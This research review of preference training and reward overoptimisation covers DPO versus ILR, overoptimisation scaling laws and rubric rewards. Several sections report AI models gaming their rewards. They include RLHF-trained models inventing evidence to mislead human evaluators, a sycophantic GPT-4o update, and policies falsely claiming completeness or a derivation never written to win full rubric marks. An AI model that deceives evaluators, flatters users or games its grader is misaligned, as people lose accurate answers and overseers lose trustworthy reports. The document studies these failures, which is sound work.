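In all four settings the larger model outperformed the supervisor whose answers it had imitated, an effect called weak-to-strong generalisation. But it did much worse than the same model trained on correct demonstrations, so the feedback stage had a lot of room to improve it. With DPO, accuracy either barely changed or fell over the rounds, while ILR did better in every setting.

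The changes are small in absolute terms. GSM8K's test set has 1,319 questions, so a single score near 36% has a 95% margin of about ±2.6 points. The full range of results for Mistral 7B is only slightly wider than that, so the evidence for a decline in any one round is weak.

The sweep over the KL weight gives stronger evidence that flawed comparisons can do harm. Ye and colleagues varied β from about 0.1 to 10 on GSM8K and measured accuracy after four rounds with three judges: the flawed small model, an oracle that checked answers against the true solution, and an equal mix of the two. A smaller β, which lets the policy move further from its starting point, gave a larger gain with the oracle. With the flawed judge, a small β lowered accuracy, and only a narrow range of larger values improved it.

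A policy that has learned mistakes from its demonstrations needs large changes, but large changes are risky when the comparisons are flawed. The researchers attribute the losses to overoptimisation because weaker regularisation made them worse. They did not test PPO with a separate reward model, which may respond differently to the same labels.

Two further runs with the oracle help separate the effects of bad demonstrations from those of bad feedback. DPO improved the policy that had imitated flawed demonstrations, so a bad start alone did not prevent progress. DPO was even more effective when the researchers first removed the incorrect demonstrations and trained the starting policy on the rest. No run tested the fourth combination, a good start with a flawed judge, so we cannot tell how much the same bad comparisons would have harmed a policy that had little room to improve.

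### Using comparisons to repair the demonstrations

ILR spends the same kind of feedback differently. Instead of training the policy on preference pairs, it uses the judge's choices to edit the demonstrations and then repeats supervised fine-tuning. Each round has five steps:

1. Split the demonstrations into two halves.
2. Train one model on each half.
3. Have each model answer the prompts in the half it did not see.
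4. Ask the judge to compare each new answer with the existing demonstration.
5. Replace the demonstration where the judge prefers the new answer, up to 15% of the dataset per round, with the most confident choices first.

A new model then learns from the edited dataset, beginning again from the pretrained weights.

The split matters because a model tends to repeat the errors in its training examples. On prompts it has not seen, it more often produces a better response than the flawed demonstration.

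Whether the dataset improves depends on the proposals as well as the judge. Let u be the share of pairs in which the old demonstration is wrong and the new answer right, and d the share in which the old one is right and the new one wrong. If the judge picks correctly in a fraction q of both kinds of pair, and the cap on replacements is ignored, the share of correct demonstrations changes by

u·q − d·(1 − q),

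which is positive when q > d/(u + d). Ye and colleagues give the condition as a judge that chooses the better response more than half the time. That is exact when u equals d. With u at 12% and d at 8%, the judge has to be right more than 40% of the time, but with the two figures swapped the threshold rises to 60%.

The share of correct demonstrations on GSM8K rose steadily even with the flawed judge. With the oracle, it approached and in places passed the accuracy of a model trained on correct answers. The comparisons were necessary, because performance got worse when the researchers replaced the same share of demonstrations with model answers without judging them. ILR also moved the policy much further from its starting point than DPO did, measured by KL divergence after a single round, and still improved it.

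The researchers then replaced the small models with people working under time pressure. Paid workers wrote 1,000 responses to everyday instructions, spending one or two minutes on each, and Llama 3 70B was trained to imitate them. Other workers compared answers, spending 30 seconds to a minute on each comparison and making 1,000 comparisons per method in each of two rounds. Some demonstrations were plainly wrong. When asked to explain the concept of a random forest, one worker described unmapped woodland, and another worker later chose the model's explanation of the machine-learning method instead.

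DPO improved on the supervised start in this study. It gained quickly and then levelled off with a small β, and gained slowly with a large β. ILR finished ahead of both. All the win rates, as judged by GPT-4o, were roughly 40% to 50%. The pattern resembled the simulated runs with bad demonstrations and good comparisons. People under time pressure evidently wrote poor answers but could still recognise better ones, so the study does not test what happens when human comparisons are as bad as the small model's. The DPO runs at other values of β reused comparisons collected for β = 0.1, which puts them at some disadvantage in the second round because the compared answers came from a different policy.

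### When more imitation hurts and preferences help

Several recent studies report the opposite ranking, with preference training ahead of further imitation. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on a family of open language models, states that training the supervised model further on the chosen response from each preference pair lowered its scores on every evaluation. DPO on the same pairs raised them, and reinforcement learning with checkable rewards worked better when it started from the DPO model than from the supervised one.

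*From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models* (2026) found the same split on question answering. Imitating the chosen responses lowered Qwen3-8B's average F1 score, which measures word overlap with the correct answer, from 50.7 to 48.5, but preference training on the same data raised it.

In both cases the chosen responses were apparently no better than what the model could already write, so copying them held it back. DPO instead uses the contrast within each pair, so the model can still learn which qualities to favor when a mediocre answer is paired with a worse one.

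These results seem to conflict with those of Ye and colleagues, whose method, ILR, is also a form of imitation and beat DPO. The difference is probably due to different flaws in the data. In the two later studies, the pairs mostly ranked the better answer correctly, but that answer was unremarkable. In Ye and colleagues' study, the small judge often chose the worse answer, and DPO trained on its choices round after round. ILR limited how many of the judge's choices took effect and started each new model afresh. This explanation remains a guess because no experiment has varied the quality of the chosen answers and the accuracy of the choices separately.

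Training on ordinary preference datasets usually improves a model over its supervised start, though seldom on every test. *SLIME* (2026) reports scores for three small models before and after DPO. On Arena-Hard, which counts wins against a baseline model, all three improved, from 7.5 to 11.1, from 32.1 to 39.0 and from 7.6 to 11.8, with error bars of one or two points. On MT-Bench, where a judge model grades conversations out of ten, the first and third models improved by about 0.4, while the second fell from 5.40 to 5.30. MT-Bench has only 80 questions, so that drop is weak evidence of harm, especially since the same model gained the most on Arena-Hard.

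*StatLLaMA* (2026) reports a similar result for a specialised model, using DPO after running into limitations with GRPO. DPO started from the supervised model that was strongest in statistics, whose general abilities had suffered. It raised that model's scores on school mathematics and science questions and slightly improved its statistics score.

*Convex Optimization for Alignment and Preference Learning on a Single GPU* (2026) reports that DPO applied directly to a pretrained model, with no supervised stage, often performs worse than a large supervised model. Like some of the robot runs, such a policy ends below the imitation baseline without having declined from it.

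### Approval without correctness

All these verdicts depend on a judge, and fine-tuning can affect the judge as well as the answers. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) compared supervised models with their PPO-trained successors on two tasks with known correct answers. The model either chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice, or wrote a program.

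The researchers tried two reward models for the reading task, one trained on human ratings of answers and arguments, and the other on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare chatbots. The programming reward depended on only the two easiest tests for each problem, because people in a pilot study usually wrote two or three simple tests themselves. They then hired 35 native English speakers and 10 computing and engineering students to judge outputs on 250 questions per task, with three minutes for each reading question and ten for each program.

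Correctness barely changed in any of the three experiments, but human approval rose in all of them. The last column shows how often people accepted an answer when both the supervised and fine-tuned models were wrong.

| Task and reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, ratings of arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
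| Reading, Chatbot Arena | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easy tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

With two possible answers, an error rate of 58.5% is worse than guessing. The increases in approval are less certain than the increases in wrong answers accepted. With 250 questions, the margin of error for a difference between two approval rates is about ±9 points, and only the programming result is well above that. Both models gave wrong outputs on about 100 of the questions, so the margin for the last column is about ±13 points, which all three increases exceed.

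The evaluators' comments suggest how the models persuaded them. The supervised model often contradicted itself when arguing for a wrong answer, while the fine-tuned model stayed consistent and invented more convincing evidence. The fine-tuned model's faulty programs had fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so evaluators relied on their own quick tests, which the programs passed. In one case, the fine-tuned model's program passed 26.8% of the full test suite and the supervised model's passed 58.3%, yet the evaluator rejected only the supervised model's program.

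These policies solved about as many tasks as before, so they did not get worse under the definition of a lasting loss. But they were worse for someone who has to decide which answers to trust, even though they would have scored higher on an evaluation based on approval.

*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, is a serious challenge to the study. They examined the code and concluded that major bugs had made the training setup unrealistic and unusually easy to exploit. When they corrected the problems in one of the experiments, they found no evidence for the original claim. One weakness is visible in the original paper, which lists the question, the options and the argument as training inputs for the first reading reward, but not the passage. Without the passage, a reward model cannot check quotations, so it can only reward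 arguments that sound right.

Wen and colleagues ran their own control, rewarding the models for actual correctness. Correctness rose and the models misled people far less often, so the researchers took this as a sign that their PPO code worked. The control does not answer the objection about the reward model, because it did not use one. Until someone repeats the other experiments with the faults corrected, the results are better evidence of what a badly informed reward can do than of what standard RLHF does.

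### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

A similar gap between approval and quality appeared in ChatGPT. In late April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, and began withdrawing the update three days after the rollout was complete. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

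The GPT-4o update did worse than an earlier release of the model, which had already gone through reinforcement learning. Because the comparison was not with a supervised model, we can't tell from it whether the update was better or worse than GPT-4o's supervised start.

OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. In its early assessment, this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward signal that had limited sycophancy. But the update also changed how the model used memory and recent data, and OpenAI published no experiment that isolated the effect of the ratings.

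Before launch, the standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but no test measured sycophancy, and OpenAI went ahead because of the user results. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI promised to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. It later added that it would block a launch over such problems even when the user tests looked good.

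## How does an error in the reward model become a worse policy?

The optimal policy weights each response by exp(r̂/β), so an error in the reward model r̂ changes a response's odds exponentially. A score one unit too high multiplies those odds by 2.7 when β = 1 and by 55 when β = 0.25. An increase of 55 times can make a response that the starting policy rarely gives the tuned policy's usual answer.

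### One bad response in a hundred

Suppose a prompt has three possible responses. A is good, B is mediocre and C is worthless. The reward model scores A and B exactly right but gives C the highest score.

| Response | Starting probability | True reward | Proxy reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 0.49 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| C | 0.01 | 0 | 2 |

The starting policy's average true reward is 0.50 × 1 + 0.49 × 0.6 + 0.01 × 0 = 0.794. To find the optimal policy at β = 0.5, divide each proxy reward by 0.5, exponentiate, and multiply by the starting probability:

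- A: 0.50 × e² = 3.695
- B: 0.49 × e^1.2 = 1.627
- C: 0.01 × e⁴ = 0.546

The three weights add up to 5.867. Dividing each weight by that sum gives probabilities of 0.630, 0.277 and 0.093, so the average true reward is 0.630 + 0.277 × 0.6 = 0.796. The same steps give the other rows.

| β | A | B | C | True reward | Proxy reward | KL from start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.500 | 0.490 | 0.010 | 0.794 | 0.814 | 0 |
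| 1 | 0.584 | 0.384 | 0.032 | 0.815 | 0.878 | 0.03 |
| 0.5 | 0.630 | 0.277 | 0.093 | 0.796 | 0.982 | 0.19 |
| 0.4 | 0.623 | 0.225 | 0.152 | 0.758 | 1.062 | 0.38 |
| 0.25 | 0.437 | 0.086 | 0.477 | 0.489 | 1.442 | 1.63 |

At β = 1, the policy has mostly moved probability from B to A, which the reward model correctly prefers. C's share has tripled, but only to 3%, so the policy is still better than it was at the start. The ratio of C's probability to A's rises from 1 to 50 at the start to 1 to 18 at β = 1, and C becomes slightly more likely than A at β = 0.25. As β approaches zero, C's probability approaches 1 and the true reward falls to 0, while the proxy reward keeps rising.

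The damage also depends on how rarely the starting policy gave C. If it gave C once in ten thousand attempts, with B's probability raised to make up the difference, fine-tuning with the same faulty reward model at β = 0.25 would raise true reward from 0.80 to 0.92. At a small enough β, the policy would still end up giving C almost every time.

### A positive covariance promises only an early gain

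Calculus shows when the first step helps. Write t = 1/β for the strength of optimisation, so that t = 0 is the starting policy, and let r be the true reward. Differentiating the logarithm of the optimal policy π_t gives

d/dt log π_t(y) = r̂(y) − E_t[r̂],

where E_t is the average under π_t. A response gains probability when its proxy reward is above the current average. Multiplying by π_t(y)·r(y) and summing over responses gives the rate of change of true reward:

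d/dt E_t[r] = E_t[r·r̂] − E_t[r]·E_t[r̂] = Cov_t(r, r̂).

At t = 0, this is the covariance of true and proxy reward under the starting policy. In the example, it is 0.6764 − 0.794 × 0.814 = 0.030. Very light optimisation with β = 10 should therefore add about 0.003 to the true reward, which matches the exact calculation. If the starting covariance were negative, even the smallest step would make the policy worse.

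A positive covariance guarantees only an initial rise in true reward, because the covariance changes as the policy changes. As C becomes more common, high proxy scores increasingly coincide with low true reward. The covariance reaches zero at about β = 0.85, where true reward peaks at 0.815. It turns negative as β falls further, and by β = 0.49 true reward is back to its starting value.

With many prompts, the rate is the average of the covariances within each prompt. A reward model can look good on pooled data because it gives high scores to answers to easy prompts. That doesn't help training, which can only change how the policy answers each prompt.

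The same condition holds for methods that select among finished responses without changing the policy's weights. Best-of-n sampling draws n responses from the policy and keeps the one the reward model scores highest. A softer version picks at random, with probabilities that favour high scores. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) shows that the softer version works best when it is set so that the covariance is zero. One experiment used a proxy that matched the true reward except among the highest-scoring responses, where the relation reversed. True reward still rose and then fell as n grew. Even when only the top 5% of responses were affected, well-tuned soft selection gave about 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-n with 50 or more samples.

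Khalaf and colleagues also state a theorem that the true-reward curve has at most one peak or trough, whatever the true reward, but this needs a further condition. If the example also includes a response D that is as good as A, with a proxy reward of 3 and a starting probability of one in a million, true reward rises to 0.815, falls to about 0.13 near β = 0.15, and then climbs towards 1 as D displaces C. The curve has a single turning point if true reward rises and then falls as the proxy score increases. That is a reasonable assumption for many reward models, but it is not guaranteed to hold.

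### Reward hacking, measured from the start or from the peak

Researchers call this kind of failure reward hacking, but they define it differently. Khalaf and colleagues say it begins as soon as true reward starts to fall while the proxy keeps rising. In the example, that happens at β = 0.85, when the policy is at its best.

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, instead measure from a reference policy, which they call the base policy. Their definition has two parts:

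- A score counts as a proxy only if it has a positive correlation with the true reward over the situations and actions that the base policy produces.
- Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for that proxy earns less true reward than the base policy. The proxy is hackable if an optimal policy for it does so.

The correlation requirement excludes scores that nobody would choose as a proxy, such as the negative of the true reward, which would also ruin a policy if maximised. The base policy is the threshold because a developer who ends up below it would have done better to leave the policy alone. In the three-response example, the correlation is 0.60 and the unpenalised optimum always answers C, so the proxy is hackable. By this definition, hacking begins at β = 0.49.

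Under an earlier, stricter definition by Skalse and colleagues, a proxy was unhackable only if it matched the true reward up to scaling. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses the less strict definition from *Correlated Proxies* for its guarantees.

Laidlaw and colleagues tested the definition in five environments. Each proxy correlated with the true reward under the base policy but had a plausible flaw. The traffic proxy, for instance, was average speed, while the true reward was based on total commuting time. The trained cars blocked the motorway's on-ramps, so traffic already on the motorway moved faster while the cars on the ramps waited. The table gives the median true reward over five training runs with no penalty for leaving the base policy.

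| Environment | Flaw in the proxy | Base policy | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control (thousands) | Rewards speed, not short journeys | −2.28 | −57.38 |
| Pandemic restrictions | Omits political cost | −12.26 | −29.57 |
| Insulin dosing (thousands) | Puts the cost of insulin first | −72.6 | −599.0 |
| Language model | Small reward model stands in for a larger one | 16.37 | 9.16 |
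| Watering tomatoes in a grid world | Rewards standing where all plants look watered | 5.86 | 2.35 |

All five policies ended below the base policy. In the language-model case, the base was the supervised starting policy, and the trained policy ended 7.2 points below it, nine times the spread between runs. The conditions were deliberately harsh, because developers normally use some penalty. But the results show that a proxy can match the true reward on everything the starting policy usually does and still lead training to a much worse policy.

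### The rise and fall in measured runs

Measuring the whole curve takes far more human labels than most laboratories can afford. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) therefore replaced the human labellers with a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project, the "gold" reward model, and treated its scores as the truth. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the one with the higher gold score as preferred. The researchers trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90% of those labels. They then optimised a supervised policy against each proxy, by PPO with no KL penalty or by best-of-n, and tracked the gold score.

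One test question, "What is full of holes but still holds water?", illustrates what the proxy missed. Among ten of the policy's answers, the one with the highest proxy score was a sponge, which also had a good gold score. Among a hundred, it was a confused sentence about a tornado, with a proxy score almost four times as high as the sponge answer's but a gold score below the starting policy's average.

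Averaged over many questions, the gold score rose and then fell along smooth curves. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. The best fits were

- for reinforcement learning: R(d) = d·(a − b·log d)
- for best-of-n: R(d) = d·(a − b·d)

where a and b are fitted constants that differ between the two methods. (The paper writes them as α and β, but they have nothing to do with the KL weight.) The constant a sets the early gain, and b sets how strongly the errors eventually bite.

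Random noise in the proxy would not produce this shape. Suppose the proxy equals the true reward plus independent noise and both are normally distributed. When the proxy score rises by one unit, the expected true reward then rises by

Var(true) / (Var(true) + Var(noise)).

If the two variances are equal, half of the apparent gain is real. Noise of this kind makes the improvement smaller than it looks but never turns it into a loss. The policy gets worse only if the noise has much heavier tails, or if the errors grow as the policy moves away from the reward model's training data. Gao and colleagues think the second cause was mainly responsible. They give the example of a reward model trained on data in which longer answers are always better, which will keep rewarding length beyond the point where it helps. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes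 the same mechanism, in which optimisation pushes the policy into regions that the evaluator's training data barely covered. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) adds that a fixed reward model's errors get worse as the policy's responses shift.

Larger reward models were less prone to overoptimisation. With the policy held at 1.2 billion parameters, b shrank smoothly as the reward model grew. In the reinforcement-learning runs a hardly changed, so by the fitted formula the peak is higher and further from the start with a larger reward model. Training the reward model on more comparisons also helped.

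The size of the policy mattered less. A 6-billion-parameter policy started with a higher gold score than a 1.2-billion-parameter one and gained less from the same reward model. But its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between its proxy and gold scores was almost the same. This is some evidence against the expectation that a more capable policy would find the reward model's errors sooner, but two sizes are too few to settle the question, and both policies were small by today's standards.

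### Where the curve returns to the starting score

A policy whose gold score has fallen from its peak may still be better than the starting policy. The researchers shifted the scores of every reward model so that the starting policy's average was 0. The fitted curves can therefore show how far training has to go before the gold score drops below 0 and the policy is worse than when it started.

For reinforcement learning, setting the derivative a − b·log d − b to zero puts the peak at log d = a/b − 1. The score returns to zero at log d = a/b, where d is e times its value at the peak and the KL divergence, d², is e² (about 7.4) times its value at the peak. For best-of-n, the peak is at d = a/(2b) and the score returns to zero at d = a/b, which is twice the distance and 4 times the KL divergence. These ratios don't depend on a or b, and the peak determines the rest of each curve. At x times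 the peak's distance, the gain is x(1 − log x) times its maximum for reinforcement learning and x(2 − x) times its maximum for best-of-n.

| KL divergence, relative to the peak's | Gain remaining, reinforcement learning | Gain remaining, best-of-n |
|---|---|---|
| One quarter | 85% | 75% |
| Equal | 100% | 100% |
| Twice | 92% | 83% |
| 4 times | 61% | 0% |
| 7.4 times | 0% | −195% |

By these fits, stopping somewhat early loses little of the improvement, and a run ends below its starting score only if its KL divergence exceeds about 7.4 times the value at the peak. Reaching that point takes far fewer than 7.4 times as many updates, however, because Gao and colleagues found that, without a penalty, KL divergence in PPO grows roughly with the square of the number of updates. A run that peaks after 1,000 updates would then be back at its starting score after about 2,700.

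Best-of-n is harder to over-optimize with because its KL divergence, log n − (n − 1)/n, grows very slowly with n. If the gain peaks at 54 samples, where the divergence is 3, it is gone at a divergence of 12, or about 440,000 samples. But with a weak reward model, where the gain peaks at 11 samples, about 1,100 would be enough to erase it. Divergences are not comparable between best-of-n and reinforcement learning, since reinforcement learning needed a much larger divergence to reach the same gold score.

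These crossing points depend on the accuracy of the formulas. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula from runs of up to 1,000 samples and then correctly predicted results up to 60,000. The formula for reinforcement learning has an infinite slope at zero, so they expect it to fail near the start. For most of the work they used one model family and one set of instructions, and their gold labels contained none of the mistakes that people make. If people's judgements differ from what the designers want, the true curve could turn down earlier than the gold curve.

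The formula also gives a rough estimate of how much fresh feedback helps. Suppose the developers divide a run into k equal stretches and train a new reward model before each one, while a and b stay the same. The gold score at distance d increases by b·d·log k, and the distance at which it returns to zero is multiplied by k. With two stretches, the policy would therefore reach four times the KL divergence before the score returned to zero. The assumption that a and b stay the same must fail for very short stretches.

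### Rubric rewards in 2026

Developers now often replace the learned reward model with a rubric, a list of criteria written for each prompt. A language model judges whether the response meets each criterion, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met. Two studies from 2026 found that policies learn to exploit these judges as well.

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, trained Qwen3 models with GRPO on medical and science rubrics, using GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, they tested the policy on a separate benchmark from the same field, and both GPT-4o-mini and a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded the answers. On the medical benchmark, the largest model's score from Claude peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while its score from GPT-4o-mini kept rising to 72%. The table compares each model's best score from Claude with its average over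 steps 400 to 600.

| Model size | Medical, best | Medical, late average | Science, best | Science, late average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 31.2% | 28.2% | 67.5% | 50.4% |
| 4 billion | 27.9% | 23.2% | 63.2% | 41.6% |
| 1.7 billion | 19.8% | 16.3% | 50.3% | 34.4% |

Each best score is the highest of about 30 noisy tests, which exaggerates the fall. This could explain part of the 3 to 5 point declines in medicine, but not the 16 to 22 point declines in science. The training judge's errors were almost all too lenient. In the 8-billion-parameter model's answers at step 600, it accepted criteria that the stronger judge rejected in 41.5% of all gradings in medicine and 43.4% in science, while the reverse error never exceeded about 3%. Late in training, the answers consisted largely of headings and placeholder lists, and every science answer reached the length limit.

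The researchers left out a random part of each rubric at every training step so that no single criterion was always there to exploit. Dropping about half the criteria left the 8-billion-parameter model's best medical score almost unchanged and raised its late average by 2 points in medicine and 7 in science. Giving extra weight to the criteria on which responses differed most produced a policy that finished below the one trained on the plain rubric. All but one of the settings had only a single training run.

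These results show a decline from peak performance, which is reward hacking in Khalaf's sense. The tables give no scores for the policy before training, so they do not show whether any policy ended up worse than it started.

The second study, *OPD Before RL* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026), compared two ways to prepare a model for rubric-based reinforcement learning. One was supervised fine-tuning on answers from a larger teacher model that could see the rubric. The other was on-policy distillation, in which the student writes its own answers and learns to match the teacher's probabilities for each next token. The same judge, Qwen3-32B, then supplied the rewards for both.

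After 600 steps of reinforcement learning on science questions, the model that began with supervised fine-tuning had an average score of 0.830. In many of its answers, it simply asserted that the answer was complete, correct and well organised. On one physics problem, it claimed to give a full derivation of at least 7,000 words, gave none, and received full marks. A search for such phrases flagged 75% of the answers. When the same judge regraded those with instructions to ignore unsupported claims and quote evidence, the average fell to 0.404. For the model prepared by distillation, the average fell only from 0.894 to 0.889.

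The teacher's instructions may explain the difference. Wang and colleagues told the teacher to maximise the rubric score, so its answers may have included claims of compliance, which the student then copied. In terms of the three-response example, imitation would have raised the starting probability of C. But a second run, without that instruction to the teacher, also went wrong. The policy learned to write outlines of what an answer should discuss, and its score fell from 0.677 to 0.362 when its answers were regraded.

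The fall from 0.830 to 0.404 compares two gradings of the same answers, so it measures how much the judge overrated the answers, not how much the policy declined. Answers to held-out questions, which GPT-4o-mini graded under similarly strict instructions, give a better comparison with the starting point. The models scored higher on these after reinforcement learning than after supervised fine-tuning alone in all seven combinations of model and benchmark. On the science questions, the smaller model rose from 0.606 to 0.682 and the larger from 0.682 to 0.815. The evidence therefore suggests that the policies improved on their starting point, but by less than their reward indicated.

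### Why a more accurate reward model need not give a better policy

Developers usually judge a reward model by its accuracy, the share of response pairs that it ranks correctly. Accuracy on the starting policy's responses can miss an error that matters only after the policy changes. In the three-response example, 96% of pairs of different responses drawn from the starting policy consist of A and B, which the reward model ranks correctly. At β = 0.25, the new policy gives C almost half the time, and the same reward model's accuracy on the new policy's pairs is 13%.

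Accuracy also doesn't measure how far apart the scores are. The covariance that drives improvement cannot exceed the product of the standard deviations of the true and proxy rewards. A reward model that ranks everything correctly but gives the policy's usual responses nearly equal scores will therefore improve the policy very slowly. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves a version of this for the gradient-based training that developers use in practice. The time needed for a given improvement grows at least as fast as the variance of the proxy reward to the power −1/3, so cutting the variance to an eighth doubles this lower bound.

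They tested the idea on a supervised model with 2.8 billion parameters, again using a strong reward model as the true reward. They trained five reward models on different mixtures of the policy's own responses and responses from other models. They made a sixth by compressing the true scores while keeping their order, and also trained directly on the true reward. All the rewards were on a common scale.

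| Reward | Variance under the starting policy | Accuracy on its own responses | Accuracy on other models' responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained only on the policy's responses | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Half and half | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Trained only on other models' responses | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Compressed true reward | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

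The compressed reward ranked every pair correctly, yet training on it raised the true reward much more slowly than training on less accurate reward models did. For the first couple of epochs, training on one of the learned proxies worked better than training on the true reward. After one epoch, the gain in true reward correlated at 0.83 with variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own responses. An average of variance and accuracy predicted the gain best, with a correlation of 0.94. These correlations come from only a handful of reward models, including one built to have perfect accuracy and low variance, so the negative correlation with accuracy may not hold in general.

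A reward model that ranks all the responses to each prompt correctly may train a policy slowly, but its covariance with the true reward cannot be negative under any policy, so the optimal penalised policy is never worse than the starting one. This guarantee does not extend to inaccurate reward models. Razin and colleagues found that with longer training on a proxy, the true reward levelled off sooner and could decline. Reward models that were accurate on other models' responses but not on the policy's own tended to train the policy poorly and to cause reward hacking.

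The best reward model also depends on the policy being trained. In an experiment that used four public reward models to train several starting policies, no single reward model gave the largest true gain for all of them. The reward model with the lowest score on a standard accuracy benchmark produced the highest variance for every policy and the largest rise in proxy reward, but that rise did not carry over to the true reward because the model ranked outputs poorly.

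## How much feedback is enough, and how many wrong labels can it contain?

The amount of feedback needed depends on how much the model has to learn from the labels and on what kind of mistakes they contain. In one language-model experiment, a reward model learned almost nothing from 2,000 comparisons. In a robot simulation, 40 labelled trajectories were enough to change which way the arm went around a set of obstacles. More labels average out random mistakes, but they reinforce mistakes that always favour the same feature.

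### When a reward model starts to learn

Gao and colleagues also trained reward models on far fewer comparisons than the 90,000 they used for their main overoptimisation curves. Below about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size predicted the gold model's choices hardly better than chance, and optimising against them barely raised the gold score. Above that, every reward model improved with more data, and the larger ones generally improved faster.

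A reward model that gives both responses equal probability has a loss of log 2, about 0.693. Averaged over model sizes, the loss was 0.686 after 2,000 comparisons and 0.655 after 8,000. At these losses, a model equally confident about every pair would pick the better response about 56% and 64% of the time. Training on the same 2,000 comparisons four times was no substitute for new ones, since it lowered the loss only to 0.684 and left the gold score unchanged.

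The threshold of 2,000 labels may not hold elsewhere. Larger reward models did not pass it much earlier than small ones, which contradicted other results inside OpenAI, so the researchers warn that this finding could be a quirk of their setup. Because human choices contain mistakes and the gold labels do not, a reward model trained on human choices would probably need more labels.

### Dividing a budget between demonstrations and comparisons

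A fixed budget for training data has to be split between demonstrations and preference pairs. In *Balancing the Budget*, Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter (2025) carried out more than 1,000 fine-tuning runs to find the best split. They started from pretrained models of 1 to 8 billion parameters and used budgets of 100 to 20,000 examples, of which 100%, 75%, 50%, 25% or none were demonstrations. They trained the models first to imitate the demonstrations and then on the preference pairs, usually with DPO. The four tasks were summarising Reddit posts, giving helpful answers, following precise instructions and solving school mathematics problems.

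With fewer than 1,000 examples, using only demonstrations worked best. As the number of examples grew, the best mix included a larger share of comparisons, often about three for every demonstration. The split could matter more than the total number of examples. On summarisation, helpfulness and mathematics, 5,000 examples with a quarter of them demonstrations did as well as 20,000 with three quarters demonstrations.

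Training without any demonstrations worked poorly, especially in mathematics. Small models improved little or not at all when DPO started directly from the pretrained model. With enough data, larger models improved at summarising and following instructions, but only modestly at mathematics. When the researchers fixed the budget at 10,000 examples, devoting less than 10% of it to demonstrations, rather than none, raised results by 15% to 20% on analytical tests such as GSM8K. Instruction following improved more gradually.

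The pretrained model's style of answering explains the difference. The researchers read 50 of its answers to mathematics problems and found that it often gave a word or a phrase with no working, even when prompted to reason step by step. That model was also DPO's reference policy, so a style of answer that it almost never produced would stay rare unless β was very small. Lowering β helped slightly. A few hundred or a thousand demonstrations work better because they make worked solutions common in the reference policy before DPO begins. Even then, the best split in mathematics was only modestly better than demonstrations alone.

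These budgets assume that a demonstration costs the same as a comparison, which is seldom true. Generating the mathematics data with GPT-4o cost $0.0023 per demonstration and $0.0011 per comparison. For human work, Raghavendra and colleagues cite estimates of $0.50 to $1.00 for a demonstration and $0.67 for a comparison. If a demonstration costs twice as much as a comparison, the money for 1,000 demonstrations buys 2,000 comparisons, which strengthens the case for comparisons once the model has learned the basic format. Demonstrations were the better purchase only when the budget was small or when they cost much less than comparisons.

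The result for small budgets does not show that a few hundred comparisons damage a policy. With a budget of 800 examples, a policy that imitates 200 demonstrations and then trains on 600 comparisons may improve on its starting point and still perform worse than a policy that imitates 800 demonstrations, because the comparison training started from a weaker policy.

### Using demonstrations to narrow the search

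Demonstrations can also reduce the number of comparisons needed, by ruling out policies that the comparisons would otherwise have to test. Macuglia and colleagues built an algorithm on this idea, called BRIDGE, which works in three steps:

1. Clone the demonstrations, and use the same data to estimate how the environment responds to each action.
2. Draw a ball around the cloned policy that is large enough to contain the demonstrator's policy with high probability.
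3. Repeatedly choose two policies inside the ball about which the algorithm is most uncertain, ask which of their trajectories is better, and discard policies that the answers have ruled out.

The ball is a confidence set, and its size is a Hellinger distance, which measures how differently two policies distribute their trajectories. The distance is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they have no trajectory in common. With n demonstrations of H steps each, the paper proves that a sufficient radius is

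[c₁ + c₂·(1 + √(H·(1 + 2c₁/(γ_min·√n))))] / √n.

The terms c₁ and c₂ grow with the number of states and actions, and c₂ also grows very slowly with n. The quantity γ_min is the smallest nonzero probability with which the demonstrator visits any state-action pair. For large n the radius shrinks roughly as 1/√n, so four times as many demonstrations roughly halve it.

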